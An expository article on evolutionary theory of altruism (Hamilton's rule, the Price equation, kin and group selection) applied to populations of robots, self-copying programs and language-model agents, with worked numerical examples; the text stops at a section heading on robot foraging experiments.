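# Can natural selection among artificial agents favour altruism? Theory and simulation evidence

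## What altruism and fitness mean for programs that copy themselves

In evolutionary biology, altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own lifetime reproduction and raises another's. A classic example is the honey bee worker, which feeds her mother's larvae and has no offspring of her own. Biologists developed the theory for living things, but it applies to anything that makes copies of itself with heritable differences. Researchers have evolved robot controllers since the early 1990s and have also run populations of small computer programs that copy themselves. The theory also applies to AI agents once a person or an automatic process copies the agents that do well and drops the rest.

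An altruistic agent, which gives up some of its own copies so that others can make more, should leave fewer descendants. Those descendants inherit the disposition, so it should become rarer with every generation. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes the same puzzle, in which selfish replicators forgo some of their reproductive potential to help one another. Self-destruction is even harder to explain, because a heritable instruction that always destroyed its bearer before the first copy would disappear in one generation. Any such instruction that lasts must therefore be conditional, so that only a few of the many agents carrying it act on it.

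Whether altruism can still spread depends on which agents interact and compete with each other, and on whose success counts as fitness. Fitness here means the expected number of copies or offspring an agent leaves.

### The conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals differ in form and behaviour (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection. Lewontin's 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, adds that the three conditions are sufficient as well as necessary.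 If that is right, a population of AI agents that meets them should evolve even if nobody set out to breed it.

| | Robot controller | Self-copying program | AI agent with copied instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Connection strengths in the neural network differ between robots | Programs differ in their code, through copying errors | Agents run on texts that differ |
| Heredity | New genomes recombine the selected ones, with mutations | The copy contains the parent's code, errors included | The new agent starts from the parent's text, with edits |
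| Differential reproduction | Software picks the genomes with the best scores | Programs that copy faster or last longer fill more of the memory | People or other agents copy some texts more often than others |

The robot case is the clearest. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a two-wheeled robot with eight distance sensors. Its genome is a string of bits that sets the strength of each connection between sensors and wheels. The bits started out random, so the robots drove randomly at first. The better drivers in each population of 80 supplied the genomes for the next generation, and in under 100 generations most robots could get round a maze without collisions.

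A self-copying program's code includes the steps that write a duplicate elsewhere in memory, so it needs no outside breeder. Tierra and Avida are the best-known systems that run such programs.

A language-model agent is a trained model together with a written text describing its role and how it should behave. If all the agents in a population share the same model, only the text varies. Heredity then holds only if behaviour follows the text closely enough that a copy acts more like its parent than like an agent picked at random. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that evolving AI systems could also inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. This complicates the evidence, because if a model rewrites each text as it copies it and tends to make the text a little kinder, the population will become kinder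 without selection. Biologists call such a tendency mutation bias.

### What counts as altruism

The biologist W. D. Hamilton, whose 1964 papers founded the modern theory, classified social behaviours by their effects on the actor and the recipient. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) call a behaviour mutual benefit if both gain, spite if both are harmed, selfishness if the actor gains and the recipient is harmed, and altruism if the actor is harmed and the recipient gains. They count a behaviour as having a cost only if the actor leaves fewer offspring over its whole lifetime than it would have otherwise, which is a stronger condition than leaving fewer than its neighbours.

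Biological altruism, unlike the everyday kind, does not imply a conscious intention to help (*Biological Altruism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) applies the term to a hybrid cotton plant whose stunted growth leaves room for members of the parent species. By the same standard, a robot controller with a dozen neurons can be an altruist, and a language-model agent is not necessarily one just because it writes warmly about helping.

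Cooperation is a wider term than altruism. It covers behaviour that benefits another, whether or not it costs the actor anything over its lifetime. West and colleagues limit the word to behaviour that selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient. This excludes an elephant producing dung, which feeds beetles but is not selected for that reason. Floreano and Keller use the word only when both sides gain.

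In their foraging experiment, whether helping to push a large token counts as altruism depends on what else is in the arena. Ten robots push tokens towards a wall. A large token needs at least two robots and earns one point for each of the ten, while a small token earns one point only for the robot that pushes it. If the arena has only large tokens, a robot that helps to push one raises its own score, so the push is mutual benefit. If there are also small tokens, the same push means passing up an easier point. It then lowers the robot's own expected score while the other nine still gain, so it is altruism.

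Help that the recipient later returns also falls outside the definition. Robert Trivers named it "reciprocal altruism" in 1971, but West and colleagues think the name is a mistake, since an agent that withholds help now loses the larger benefit later. For simulated agents, whether such help counts as altruism depends on when selection happens. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit in round three and gets 5 back in round nine. Helping is a pure loss if selection comes after round five, but if it comes after round ten, the helper is 4 units ahead and so doesn't count as an altruist.

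Altruism is harder to identify when the helper shares in the benefit it produces for its group. Suppose one of two agents gives up 2 units to produce 6, which the pair splits equally. The helper gains 1 overall and its idle partner gains 3. Some theorists of group selection call this "weak altruism" because the helper does worse than its partner. But the helper would have gained 0 if it had done nothing, so by the absolute standard it acted to its own advantage. Much of what looks like self-sacrifice in simulations could be of this kind. To find out, researchers can compare the helper's payoff with what it would have received if it hadn't helped.

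Sometimes it is unclear who is acting. Rubin notes that when one animal ends up with another's food, the event is sharing if the original holder counts as the actor, and theft if the recipient does. The same ambiguity arises when a program copies itself by running a neighbour's code.

### Why altruists lose when partners are random

The donation game isolates the problem. Agents meet in pairs, and each either pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, or does nothing. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, an agent's payoff is:

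| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is not |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 4 | −1 |
| Non-altruist | 5 | 0 |

Two altruists do far better than two non-altruists. Yet whichever partner an agent meets, it does better by 1 if it keeps its unit.

If a large population pairs off at random and a share *p* of it is altruistic, every agent has the same chance *p* of meeting an altruist and so receives 5*p* on average. Only altruists lose 1 by helping. Suppose each agent also has a background fitness of 10 from everything else in its life, and half the population is altruistic at the start. Altruists then average 11.5 copies, non-altruists 12.5, and the whole population 12. In the next generation the altruists' share is 0.5 × 11.5/12, or about 47.9 per cent, and it keeps falling after that.

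Altruists lose share however large the benefit *b* is. In the replicator equation, the standard model in which a type's share grows with its fitness lead over the population average, the altruists' share changes at the rate −*cp*(1 − *p*), which does not depend on *b*. Altruists would still lose if the gift rose from 5 to 500, because random meeting spreads the gifts evenly over givers and non-givers. Selection removes altruists even though this lowers average fitness, which is 14 when everyone gives and 10 when nobody does.

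This argument is weak because it assumes random pairing. If altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment, they receive more of the gifts. Hamilton's rule states how much assortment is enough for altruism to spread: *rb* must be greater than *c*. Here *r*, the relatedness, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's version of the trait.

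### How simulations define fitness

Researchers can count offspring in an animal population, but in a simulation someone has to decide what leads to copying. That decision can determine whether an act is altruistic.

The experimenter often writes a score, such as how fast and straight a robot drives, and software copies the agents that score well. Fitness then depends on both the score and the copying rule. In the donation game, the same payoffs can produce different outcomes under different copying rules. When half the population is altruistic and pairs are random, a quarter of the agents receive each of the payoffs 5, 4, 0 and −1. Copying in proportion to payoff plus background reduced altruists from 50 to 47.9 per cent. If the software copies only the top-scoring quarter, it copies only non-altruists that met altruists, and altruism disappears in one generation. If it copies the top half,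 it also copies the altruists that scored 4, so altruists remain at exactly 50 per cent in that round. From any other starting mix, their share falls.

An experimenter may also add up a team's scores and give every member an equal share. In a team of two, a donation subtracts 1 from the pair's total score and adds 5, so the donor's score rises by 2 whatever its partner does. Sharing scores therefore turns the same act from altruism into mutual benefit.

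Self-copying programs don't need an assigned fitness score. They compete for memory and processor time, and their fitness is the number of copies that result, which an observer can count only afterwards. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction for AI systems in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from the environment. A breeder can reward a team for its members' sacrifices. Nobody can do that in an ecosystem, so selection favours altruism only if it leads to more copies of the code that produces it.

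### Counting help once

There are two correct ways to calculate fitness when agents affect one another's reproduction. Neighbour-modulated fitness is an agent's own reproductive success, including the effects of help it receives. Inclusive fitness leaves out the effects of that help and adds the agent's effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) describes this change as crediting offspring to the agent whose behaviour caused them, so a queen bee's larvae are credited to the workers that reared them.

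Suppose that altruists in the donation game are 15 percentage points more likely than non-altruists to have an altruistic partner. In this game that gap is the relatedness, so *r* = 0.15. On the neighbour-modulated account, an altruist loses 1 by helping and receives 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 more help than a non-altruist, so it ends up 0.25 behind. On the inclusive account, it loses 1 and gives its partner 5, of which 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 counts towards its inclusive fitness, so it again ends up 0.25 behind. Altruism therefore declines on both accounts.

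Adding help received to help given double-counts the benefits of altruism. The two add up to 1.5, and subtracting the cost of 1 makes the altruist seem 0.5 ahead when it is actually behind, so the calculation wrongly predicts that altruism will spread. Rubin discusses a common form of this mistake, which adds an agent's whole payoff to its relatives' whole payoffs, weighted by relatedness. Researchers still use this method as a rule of thumb, especially in work on animal signalling. It sometimes finds the right equilibrium, but it can badly mispredict how a population will evolve. The double counting becomes negligible when agents express the trait so rarely that an actor's partner is almost never helping too.

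Birch explains that inclusive fitness also assumes more than neighbour-modulated fitness does. Each agent's success must be a sum of separate contributions, one from each actor, and no contribution can depend on the recipient's own genotype. The donation game satisfies this assumption, but an alarm call does not if calling gives away the caller's position and so makes other animals' warnings less useful to it. Birch defends inclusive fitness as a good approximation when the competing types differ only slightly, while critics doubt that selection usually works on such small differences. Neighbour-modulated fitness is easier to measure in simulations because it only requires counting each agent's copies, whereas inclusive fitness requires a record of which agents caused them.

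### Reward and fitness

Many AI agents learn by reinforcement, in which a training procedure adjusts them to repeat rewarded actions more often. This reward is different from fitness, which is the number of copies an agent leaves, so an agent can earn high reward and still have zero fitness.

Biologists draw a similar distinction between the mechanism that produces a behaviour and the effect on fitness that explains why the behaviour exists. West and colleagues illustrate it with brain scans of people who punish cheats, which show activity in a region associated with reward. These people presumably punish because it is satisfying, but that doesn't explain why brains evolved to find it satisfying.

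An agent that earns reward each time it gives computing time to another agent will learn to do so often. If its operators copy agents according to the work each completes on its own, they will copy this agent less often because it gives time away, so it is an altruist however much reward it collects. If they copy agents according to total reward, then reward is the fitness score, and giving time away is not a sacrifice.

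Selection can also act on learned habits if a copy includes everything its parent learned. If each copy starts from the original parameters instead, it inherits only those parameters and the rule for what earns reward, and selection acts on that rule if it differs between lineages. A lineage with a built-in reward for helping will shrink if helping reduces the number of copies the helper makes and too little of the help goes to agents with the same rule.

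## The mathematics of when selection favours costly help

An altruistic lineage shrinks if too little of its help goes to agents with the same trait. Hamilton's rule, which he first derived in 1964, gives the threshold. From 1970 on, he and others derived it again from George Price's equation, which accounts for every change in a trait's frequency from one generation to the next.

### The Price equation

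Give each agent *i* in the parent generation a value *pᵢ*, which is 1 if the agent carries the trait for altruism and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these values, *p̄*, is the altruists' share of the population. Let *wᵢ* be the number of copies that agent *i* leaves, and *w̄* the average number. In the notation of van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, the Price equation is

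*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* Δ*p*)

Here Δ*p̄* is the change in the altruists' share over one generation. The covariance Cov(*w*, *p*) is the average of (*wᵢ* − *w̄*)(*pᵢ* − *p̄*) over all parents. It is positive if altruists leave more copies than non-altruists and negative if they leave fewer, so it measures selection.

The term E(*w* Δ*p*) measures mutation bias. It is the average of *wᵢ*Δ*pᵢ* over all parents, where Δ*pᵢ* is the average value among a parent's copies minus the parent's own value. Suppose half the population is altruistic and every agent leaves one copy, but copying errors turn 3 per cent of non-altruists' copies into altruists. Fitness doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero. The mutation term is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, and altruists rise from 50 to 51.5 per cent of the population without selection.

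The equation holds for any parent generation and its offspring, regardless of what happened between the two generations, so researchers can use it to make predictions only if they add an assumption about what determines fitness.

### Deriving Hamilton's rule

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, set out the derivation in a few steps. They assume that copies match their parents, so the mutation term disappears. The simplest assumption about fitness is that costs and benefits add up:

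*wᵢ* = α − *c pᵢ* + *b qᵢ* + *εᵢ*

The constant α is baseline fitness. Helping lowers an altruist's fitness by the cost *c* and raises its partner's by the benefit *b*. The value *qᵢ* is the share of altruists among agent *i*'s partners, which is either 1 or 0 if the agent has only one partner. The term *εᵢ* covers everything else that affects the agent's fitness, including luck. It averages zero and is unrelated to *p* or *q*. Additivity means that the benefit is *b* whether or not the recipient is also an altruist, and the cost is *c* whoever the partner is.

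Now put this expression for *w* into the covariance. The constant α and the luck term contribute nothing, and the covariance of *p* with itself is its variance, Var(*p*). This leaves

*w̄* Δ*p̄* = −*c* Var(*p*) + *b* Cov(*p*, *q*)

Taking Var(*p*) outside a bracket gives

*w̄* Δ*p̄* = (*rb* − *c*) Var(*p*), where *r* = Cov(*p*, *q*) / Var(*p*)

Average fitness is positive, and so is the variance as long as both types exist. The altruists' share therefore rises exactly when *rb* is greater than *c*. Relatedness, *r*, is the slope of a regression line, the amount by which an agent's expected *q* rises when its own *p* goes from 0 to 1. Under random pairing *r* is zero, so *rb* is zero and altruists lose share however large the gift is.

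This version uses neighbour-modulated fitness. Okasha and Martens note that the average effect of partners on an agent numerically equals the average effect of an agent on its partners, so the equation also holds for inclusive fitness, with *b* as the help given.

### Two groups of ten

Suppose a population consists of two groups of ten agents, one with 8 altruists and the other with 2. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 10. Each altruist loses 1 unit of fitness and gives 5 units to its nine groupmates, who each get 5/9.

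| | Group with 8 altruists | Group with 2 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of an altruist | 10 − 1 + 7 × 5/9 = 12.89 | 10 − 1 + 1 × 5/9 = 9.56 |
| Fitness of a non-altruist | 10 + 8 × 5/9 = 14.44 | 10 + 2 × 5/9 = 11.11 |
| Copies of altruists | 103.1 | 19.1 |
| Copies of all agents | 132 | 108 |
| Altruists' share before | 80% | 20% |
| Altruists' share after | 78.1% | 17.7% |

The altruists' share falls within each group, but altruists produce 122.2 of the 240 copies overall, so their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 50.9 per cent. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the group with more altruists produces more copies, and most of those copies are altruists.

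Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Of the ten altruists, eight have 7 altruists among their nine groupmates and two have 1, so the average share is 58/90, or 0.644. For the ten non-altruists the average is 32/90, or 0.356. The difference is *r* = 26/90, about 0.289, so *rb* is about 1.444, which exceeds the cost of 1 by 0.444. With a variance of 0.25 and an average fitness of 12, the equation gives a change Δ*p̄* of 0.444 × 0.25/12, or about 0.009.

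Group selection gives another way to calculate this gain. If each group had kept its original mix and only the group sizes had changed, altruists would have reached 53 per cent, a gain of 3 points. Their decline within the groups subtracts 2.1 points, which leaves the same gain of 0.9. The group version of Price's equation separates these two effects in general.

The result depends on how unevenly the altruists are spread between groups. If the groups have 7 and 3 altruists, and the costs and benefits are the same as before, relatedness is only 0.067 and *rb* is 0.33. Altruists then fall from 50 to 48.6 per cent.

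If the original two groups keep growing without exchanging members, the altruists' overall share peaks at about 58 per cent around the eighth generation and then falls without recovering. By then nearly all the agents belong to the group that started with 8 altruists, so too little difference between groups remains to offset the altruists' decline within each group. Altruism can keep rising only if something makes groups differ again, such as a few related agents founding new groups.

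### Relatedness between copies

Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, give relatedness two fixed points. An individual has a relatedness of 1 to itself and 0 to a random member of the population. If *Q* is the chance that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, relatedness is

*r* = (*Q* − *p̄*) / (1 − *p̄*)

If *Q* is 0.9 and half the population is altruistic, *r* is 0.8. If 90 per cent is altruistic, *r* is zero, because an altruist's partner is then no more likely to be an altruist than a random member of the population.

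An agent that helps only its exact copies has *Q* = 1, and so *r* = 1, as long as the population also contains different agents. If all the agents are identical, *Q* and *p̄* are both 1, so the formula for *r* becomes 0/0 and *r* is undefined. With no variation to select on, Var(*p*) is zero and the Price equation gives no change, however well the agents treat each other.

When all competing agents run the same language model, the parameters they share cannot make one agent leave more copies than another. Selection can act only on what differs between the agents, such as their written instructions. For a trait in the instructions, these parameters add nothing to relatedness, *r*. The shared parameters would matter if some competitors ran a different model.

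Relatedness usually comes from shared ancestry, but anything else that brings carriers of a trait together also produces it. One example is a green beard, a visible marker tied to altruism. Relatedness can also be negative. In a group of ten with five altruists, each altruist has four altruists among its nine groupmates and each non-altruist has five, because no agent is its own groupmate. If the whole population consists of such groups, *r* is −1/9.

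The choice of comparison population matters most when agents compete locally. In the two-group example, *r* was 0.289 because all twenty agents competed for places in the next generation. If each group instead had a fixed number of places that only its own members could fill, the comparison population would be the group. Within either group *r* is −1/9, so altruism would decline. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule still gives the correct condition under local competition if relatedness is measured relative to the local competitors.

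### When relatives are also competitors

Hamilton suggested in 1964 that altruism might evolve in "viscous" populations, where offspring stay near their parents, because neighbours would tend to be relatives. This would work even for organisms that cannot recognise kin. But relatives who stay near each other also compete for the same places, and *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) showed that in a simple model the two effects cancel exactly.

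Taylor models an infinitely large population divided into patches, each with room for *N* breeding females. An altruist gives up *c* offspring and creates *b* extra offspring, spread evenly over all the females on her patch, including herself. All the mothers then die. Each daughter stays with a fixed probability *s* and otherwise leaves for a distant patch. The daughters on each patch, both natives and immigrants, then compete for its *N* places. Taylor assumes weak selection, meaning that *b* and *c* are small compared with baseline fitness.

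In the version with asexual reproduction, let *R* be a mother's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. An act of altruism then has three effects on her inclusive fitness. She loses *c* offspring of her own, each with relatedness 1. The patch gains *b* offspring with average relatedness *R*. And the net addition of *b* − *c* offspring crowds out others: a fraction *s* of them stay and take places, and the ones they displace are natives with probability *s*, in which case they too have relatedness *R*. The total is

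−*c* + *bR* − *s*²(*b* − *c*)*R*

Relatedness depends on *s*. Two random offspring on a patch have the same mother with probability 1/*N*. If they have different mothers, both mothers were born on the patch with probability *s*², and the offspring are then related by *R*. So *R* = 1/*N* + *s*²*R*(*N* − 1)/*N*. Substituting this into the total cancels *s*, so altruism spreads only if *b*/*N* is greater than *c*.

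In patches of ten from which one daughter in ten leaves, *R* is about 0.37. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, altruism declines even though *bR* is 1.85, because the four additional offspring displace relatives worth 1.20, making the total 1.85 − 1 − 1.20 = −0.35. The benefit would have to exceed 10 for altruism to spread. If nine daughters in ten leave, relatives hardly compete, but *R* drops to about 0.10, so the benefit must still exceed 10. The altruist herself gets back a tenth of the benefit, so a benefit that large covers her whole cost. The only help that spreads is therefore not altruism, because it leaves the helper better off.

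The cancellation is exact only under these assumptions, and Taylor himself pointed out one way round it, which is for offspring to help each other just before they disperse. If each mother has *k* offspring, selection still favours helping if *b* exceeds *Nc*, but a helper now shares the benefit with *kN* others and may get back as little as 1/*k* of its cost, or a twentieth if each mother has 20 offspring. Selection favours help most just before the population mixes, because the extra survivors then compete with strangers.

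Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, dropped the assumption that every individual leaves its patch with the same probability. In their model, individuals are more likely to leave a crowded patch, and selection strengthens this tendency until the same number stay in every patch. The extra survivors that altruism produces then all move away, so they don't crowd out their relatives. With ten breeders per patch and two in five migrants dying on the way, their formula lowers the required ratio of benefit to cost from 10 to about 3.1. The results of their 25 simulations, each with 50,000 breeders, matched the formula.

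Another assumption concerns how evenly individuals breed. Whitlock (2011) argues that true altruism can evolve in a viscous population if the effective population size is smaller than the actual size, as it commonly is in nature. This happens when, for instance, a few individuals produce most of the offspring. He concludes that local competition matters but rarely cancels the advantage completely.

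A simulated world comes close to Taylor's model if it is always full and each new copy can only take a place near its parent. It departs from the model if there is empty space to grow into or if surplus copies can move away. Spatial simulations with the same costs and benefits may therefore differ in whether selection favours altruism, depending on how they handle crowding.

### Networks and the order of birth and death

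In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues placed agents on the nodes of a fixed network, where each agent interacts only with its *k* neighbours. An altruist loses *c* for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains *b*. By their definition, selection favours altruism if a single altruist placed at random is more likely to take over the population than a mutant with no effect on fitness, which has a 1/*N* chance in a population of *N* agents.

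Their results depend on how agents replace each other.

| Copying rule | What happens at each step | Selection favours altruists if | Most neighbours allowed when *b* = 5 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | A random agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the place in proportion to their fitness | *b*/*c* > *k* | 4 |
| Imitation | A random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness | *b*/*c* > *k* + 2 | 2 |
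| Birth–death | An agent reproduces in proportion to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never | None |

Under death–birth copying, an altruist and a non-altruist may compete for the empty place between them. Altruists form clusters, and the altruist is calculated to have on average one more altruistic neighbour than its rival, which is worth *b*. Helping all *k* of its neighbours costs the altruist *kc*, so it has the advantage if *b* exceeds *kc*.

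Under birth–death copying, the altruist competes with a non-altruist right next to it. The altruist again has one more altruist among its other neighbours than the non-altruist does, but the non-altruist has the altruist itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same amount of help. Only the altruist loses fitness by helping, and under this rule no benefit is large enough to make up for that loss.

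Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the conditions for networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, the population is much larger than *k*, and selection is weak. They checked the death–birth rule by simulation in populations of 100 and 500, with a million runs for each setting. A ratio above *k* was necessary for altruism but not always sufficient, though results for the larger populations were closer to the formula. The formula fitted less well on irregular networks with many connections, where *k* is only an average.

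The order in which a program deletes and copies agents can determine whether selection favours altruism. On the same network and with the same payoffs, selection can favour altruism if the program deletes a random agent and lets the neighbours refill the slot, but not if it first picks a successful agent and then copies it over a neighbour. The condition for favouring altruism resembles Hamilton's rule, as Ohtsuki and colleagues note, with 1/*k* in place of relatedness. The fewer neighbours an agent has, the larger the share of its help that goes to agents of its own kind.

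### Groups that split

Altruists in the two-group example gained only while the groups differed. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, built a model in which the groups themselves reproduce, which maintains these differences. Agents play a game with members of their own group, and the payoffs set how fast they reproduce. Offspring join the parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size *n* may split in two. Another group then disappears, so the number of groups, *m*, stays the same. Groups of altruists grow faster and split more often.

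If selection is weak, splits are rare and both *n* and *m* are large, selection favours altruism when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

For selection to favour altruism, the benefit has to be only 1.1 times the cost with 100 groups of at most 10 agents, but 11 times the cost with 10 groups of at most 100. Small groups help because chance can quickly make a small group all altruists or all non-altruists, after which no altruist in it competes with a non-altruist. Groups rarely split, so most have become uniform before they divide. Having many groups also helps, because it makes selection between them more effective.

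The model assumes that agents never migrate between groups. A non-altruist that moved into a group of altruists would leave more copies than its neighbours, and its descendants could take over the group before it split.

### How general is Hamilton's rule?

An old disagreement about the value of Hamilton's rule became a public quarrel in 2010. In *The evolution of eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued that standard natural selection theory, applied to precise models of population structure, explains insect societies such as the honey bee's more simply and better than inclusive fitness does. Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that Hamilton's theory was like an epicycle, one of the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their model of the planets. More than 130 biologists signed a reply, Abbot and colleagues (2011). Van Veelen quotes Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson as writing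 that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds", and Abbot and colleagues as writing that inclusive fitness "is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

Both claims can be right, because the two sides define *b* and *c* differently. One side uses a counterfactual definition, in which *c* is what an agent would gain by not helping and *b* is what its partner would lose. The other uses a statistical definition, in which *b* and *c* are slopes of the straight-line model that best fits the fitness of everyone in the population. The definitions agree when costs and benefits are additive, but differ when the effect of helping depends on what the partner does. In Floreano and Keller's foraging experiment, for example, one robot's push on a large token achieves nothing unless a second robot joins in.

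Okasha and Martens work through the simplest case, a donation game in which two altruists who meet each receive an extra bonus. Let the benefit be 5, the cost 1, the bonus 2 and the relatedness 0.1. Without the bonus, altruism would always decline, because *rb* is 0.5, which is less than the cost. With the bonus, altruism declines only while fewer than a sixth of the agents are altruists. Above that share it spreads, because altruists meet often enough for the bonus to make up the difference between *rb* and the cost.

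| Altruists' share | Statistical *c* | Statistical *b* | *rb* − *c* | Average cost to a random non-altruist of switching to altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 5.35 | −0.12 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 80% | −0.49 | 6.49 | 1.14 | −0.44 |

The statistical version of the rule gets the direction right in every row. But its *b* and *c* change with the population, although nothing about the game has changed. Nor do they match what would happen in an experiment. The last column shows the result of turning a random non-altruist into an altruist and leaving its partner alone. At 50 per cent this agent would lose 0.10 on average, while the statistical cost is zero. Okasha and Martens conclude that the statistical cost is useful for describing evolutionary change but has no natural causal meaning, though they also explore a way to rescue one. (At 80 per cent the switch benefits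 the agent itself, so by then helping has stopped being altruism.)

Van Veelen's proposal is to fit a richer model when the straight-line one is wrong. He shows that each model of fitness yields its own exact version of the Price equation, and each version yields its own rule:

- If a trait affects only its bearer, it spreads when *c* is negative.
- If it also has an additive effect on partners, it spreads when *rb* > *c*.
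- If there is also a bonus for pairs of altruists, it spreads when *r*₀₁*b*₀₁ + *r*₁₁*b*₁₁ > *c*.

In the rule with the bonus, *b*₀₁ and *r*₀₁ are the ordinary benefit and relatedness, *b*₁₁ is the bonus, and *r*₁₁ is the chance that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, which is *r* + (1 − *r*)*p̄*. In the example, the rule becomes 0.5 + 2(0.1 + 0.9*p̄*) > 1, which is true when *p̄* is above one sixth. The benefits and costs are constants, and only *r*₁₁ changes as altruists become more common. Setting the bonus to zero gives Hamilton's rule, and setting the benefit to zero as well gives the rule for traits without social effects, which is why Van Veelen calls the rules nested. The general form allows any number of further terms, each with its own benefit and kind of relatedness.

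Van Veelen's central argument is that always getting the direction of selection right is no reason to prefer one of these rules over another. They all do so, whatever the true model is, if one calculates their coefficients from the population by regression. Even the rule that ignores partners does, because the regression then mixes the help that altruists receive into their "cost". Nobody uses that rule for social behaviour, since it hides why the behaviour spreads. Van Veelen concludes that always being right isn't a reason to prefer Hamilton's rule either where bonuses or thresholds matter. He would choose the rule whose coefficients stay constant as the population changes. On this view, it makes no sense to test whether Hamilton's rule holds, and researchers should instead find out how fitness depends on behaviour and use the rule that fits.

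Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes this framework as more realistic but points out a limit that it shares with the older regression method. Researchers can calculate the coefficients in either one only after they know how the trait's frequency changed, so neither predicts anything new. Birch compares the statistical rule to a state-by-state breakdown of a presidential election, which agrees with the overall result but doesn't forecast it. He still thinks the rule is useful for sorting explanations. If a trait becomes more common even though it lowers its bearers' own lifetime reproduction, either the benefits go to relatives or something other than selection, such as mutation or chance, is at work. When costly help becomes more common in a simulation, a neutral control helps experimenters tell these two explanations apart.

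Levin and Grafen defend inclusive fitness on practical grounds. They accept that its definition is unclear without additivity, since nobody can say which partner should get the credit for a shared bonus. But field biologists can often estimate fitness effects and relatedness without knowing genes or gene frequencies, and can then use inclusive fitness to predict what they will see. Levin and Grafen also argue that inclusive fitness is what an organism should appear designed to maximise. This quantity cannot be its number of offspring, they say, because an organism controls its own effects on others but not the help it receives.

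The argument from missing data is a much weaker defence of Hamilton's rule for artificial agents. An experimenter can read every genome, record every payoff and rerun a generation with one agent switched from selfish to altruistic, which Okasha and Martens could only imagine doing. Because the whole relation between behaviour and fitness can be measured, there is little reason to force the results into a single *b* and *c*. When payoffs are additive, Hamilton's rule does not need this defence, and it makes a real prediction that researchers have tested with simulated robots.

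### Are kin selection and group selection the same?

The group selection arguments of the 1960s deserved their bad reputation because they held that groups of cooperators do better than groups of selfish individuals but overlooked that selfish individuals do better inside each group. Modern versions count both effects. In the two-group example, a gain of 3 points between groups outweighed a loss of 2.1 within them. Hamilton's rule gave the same net gain of 0.9 without a term for group success. Many biologists conclude that kin and group selection are two descriptions of one process, and *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* also takes this view. On this view, a model such as Traulsen and Nowak's is a case of kin selection, because offspring stay with their parents and group members become relatives.

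Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues that group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent, though he observes that even supporters of group selection have tended to accept that they are. Part of his objection is mathematical. Hamilton's rule always gives the right direction of selection when the difference one agent's help makes doesn't depend on how many others help. If help works only once enough agents join in, however, no meaningful definition of costs and benefits makes the rule work every time. One can still calculate a *b* and a *c* backwards from the result, but he does not count that as an explanation.

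The other part concerns the word "kin", since Van Veelen reserves "kin selection" for cases in which agents resemble each other because they inherited the trait from the same ancestor. Groups can also differ for other reasons, such as people seeking out others who share their norms. If an operator tests a thousand agents and puts the most helpful ones in the same team, altruists will interact with other altruists, and with additive payoffs Hamilton's rule will correctly predict the outcome. But the agents in the team need not share a recent ancestor, so by his definition this is group selection without kin selection.

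The mathematical objection is strong against the claim that one pair of constants, *b* and *c*, can explain every case of group selection. It is much weaker against the claim that both methods correctly add up the same change, which nobody disputes when the statistical definitions are used. The disagreement about kinship is mostly about how to use a word, but the cause of assortment still has practical consequences. Limited dispersal makes relatives compete with each other, as Taylor's model shows. An operator who sorts agents into teams can avoid this competition by letting all the teams compete for the same places.

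The two accounts may suit different research questions even where they give the same numbers, which is the subject of *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026). One difference, Birch points out, is that Price's method of separating selection between groups from selection within them requires a population that divides into distinct groups, while the regression form of Hamilton's rule works for any population structure. Robots in separate arenas form such groups, but agents on a network don't, because each agent has its own set of neighbours and these sets overlap.

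## Experiments with simulated robots on kinship and reciprocity

Hamilton's rule is hard to test in the field because biologists can rarely work out how many offspring an animal lost by helping and how many the recipient gained. In a simulation, the experimenter can set the cost, the benefit and the relatedness before the first generation and then see whether altruism spreads. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) did this with groups of foraging robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*.

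### Keeping or sharing food

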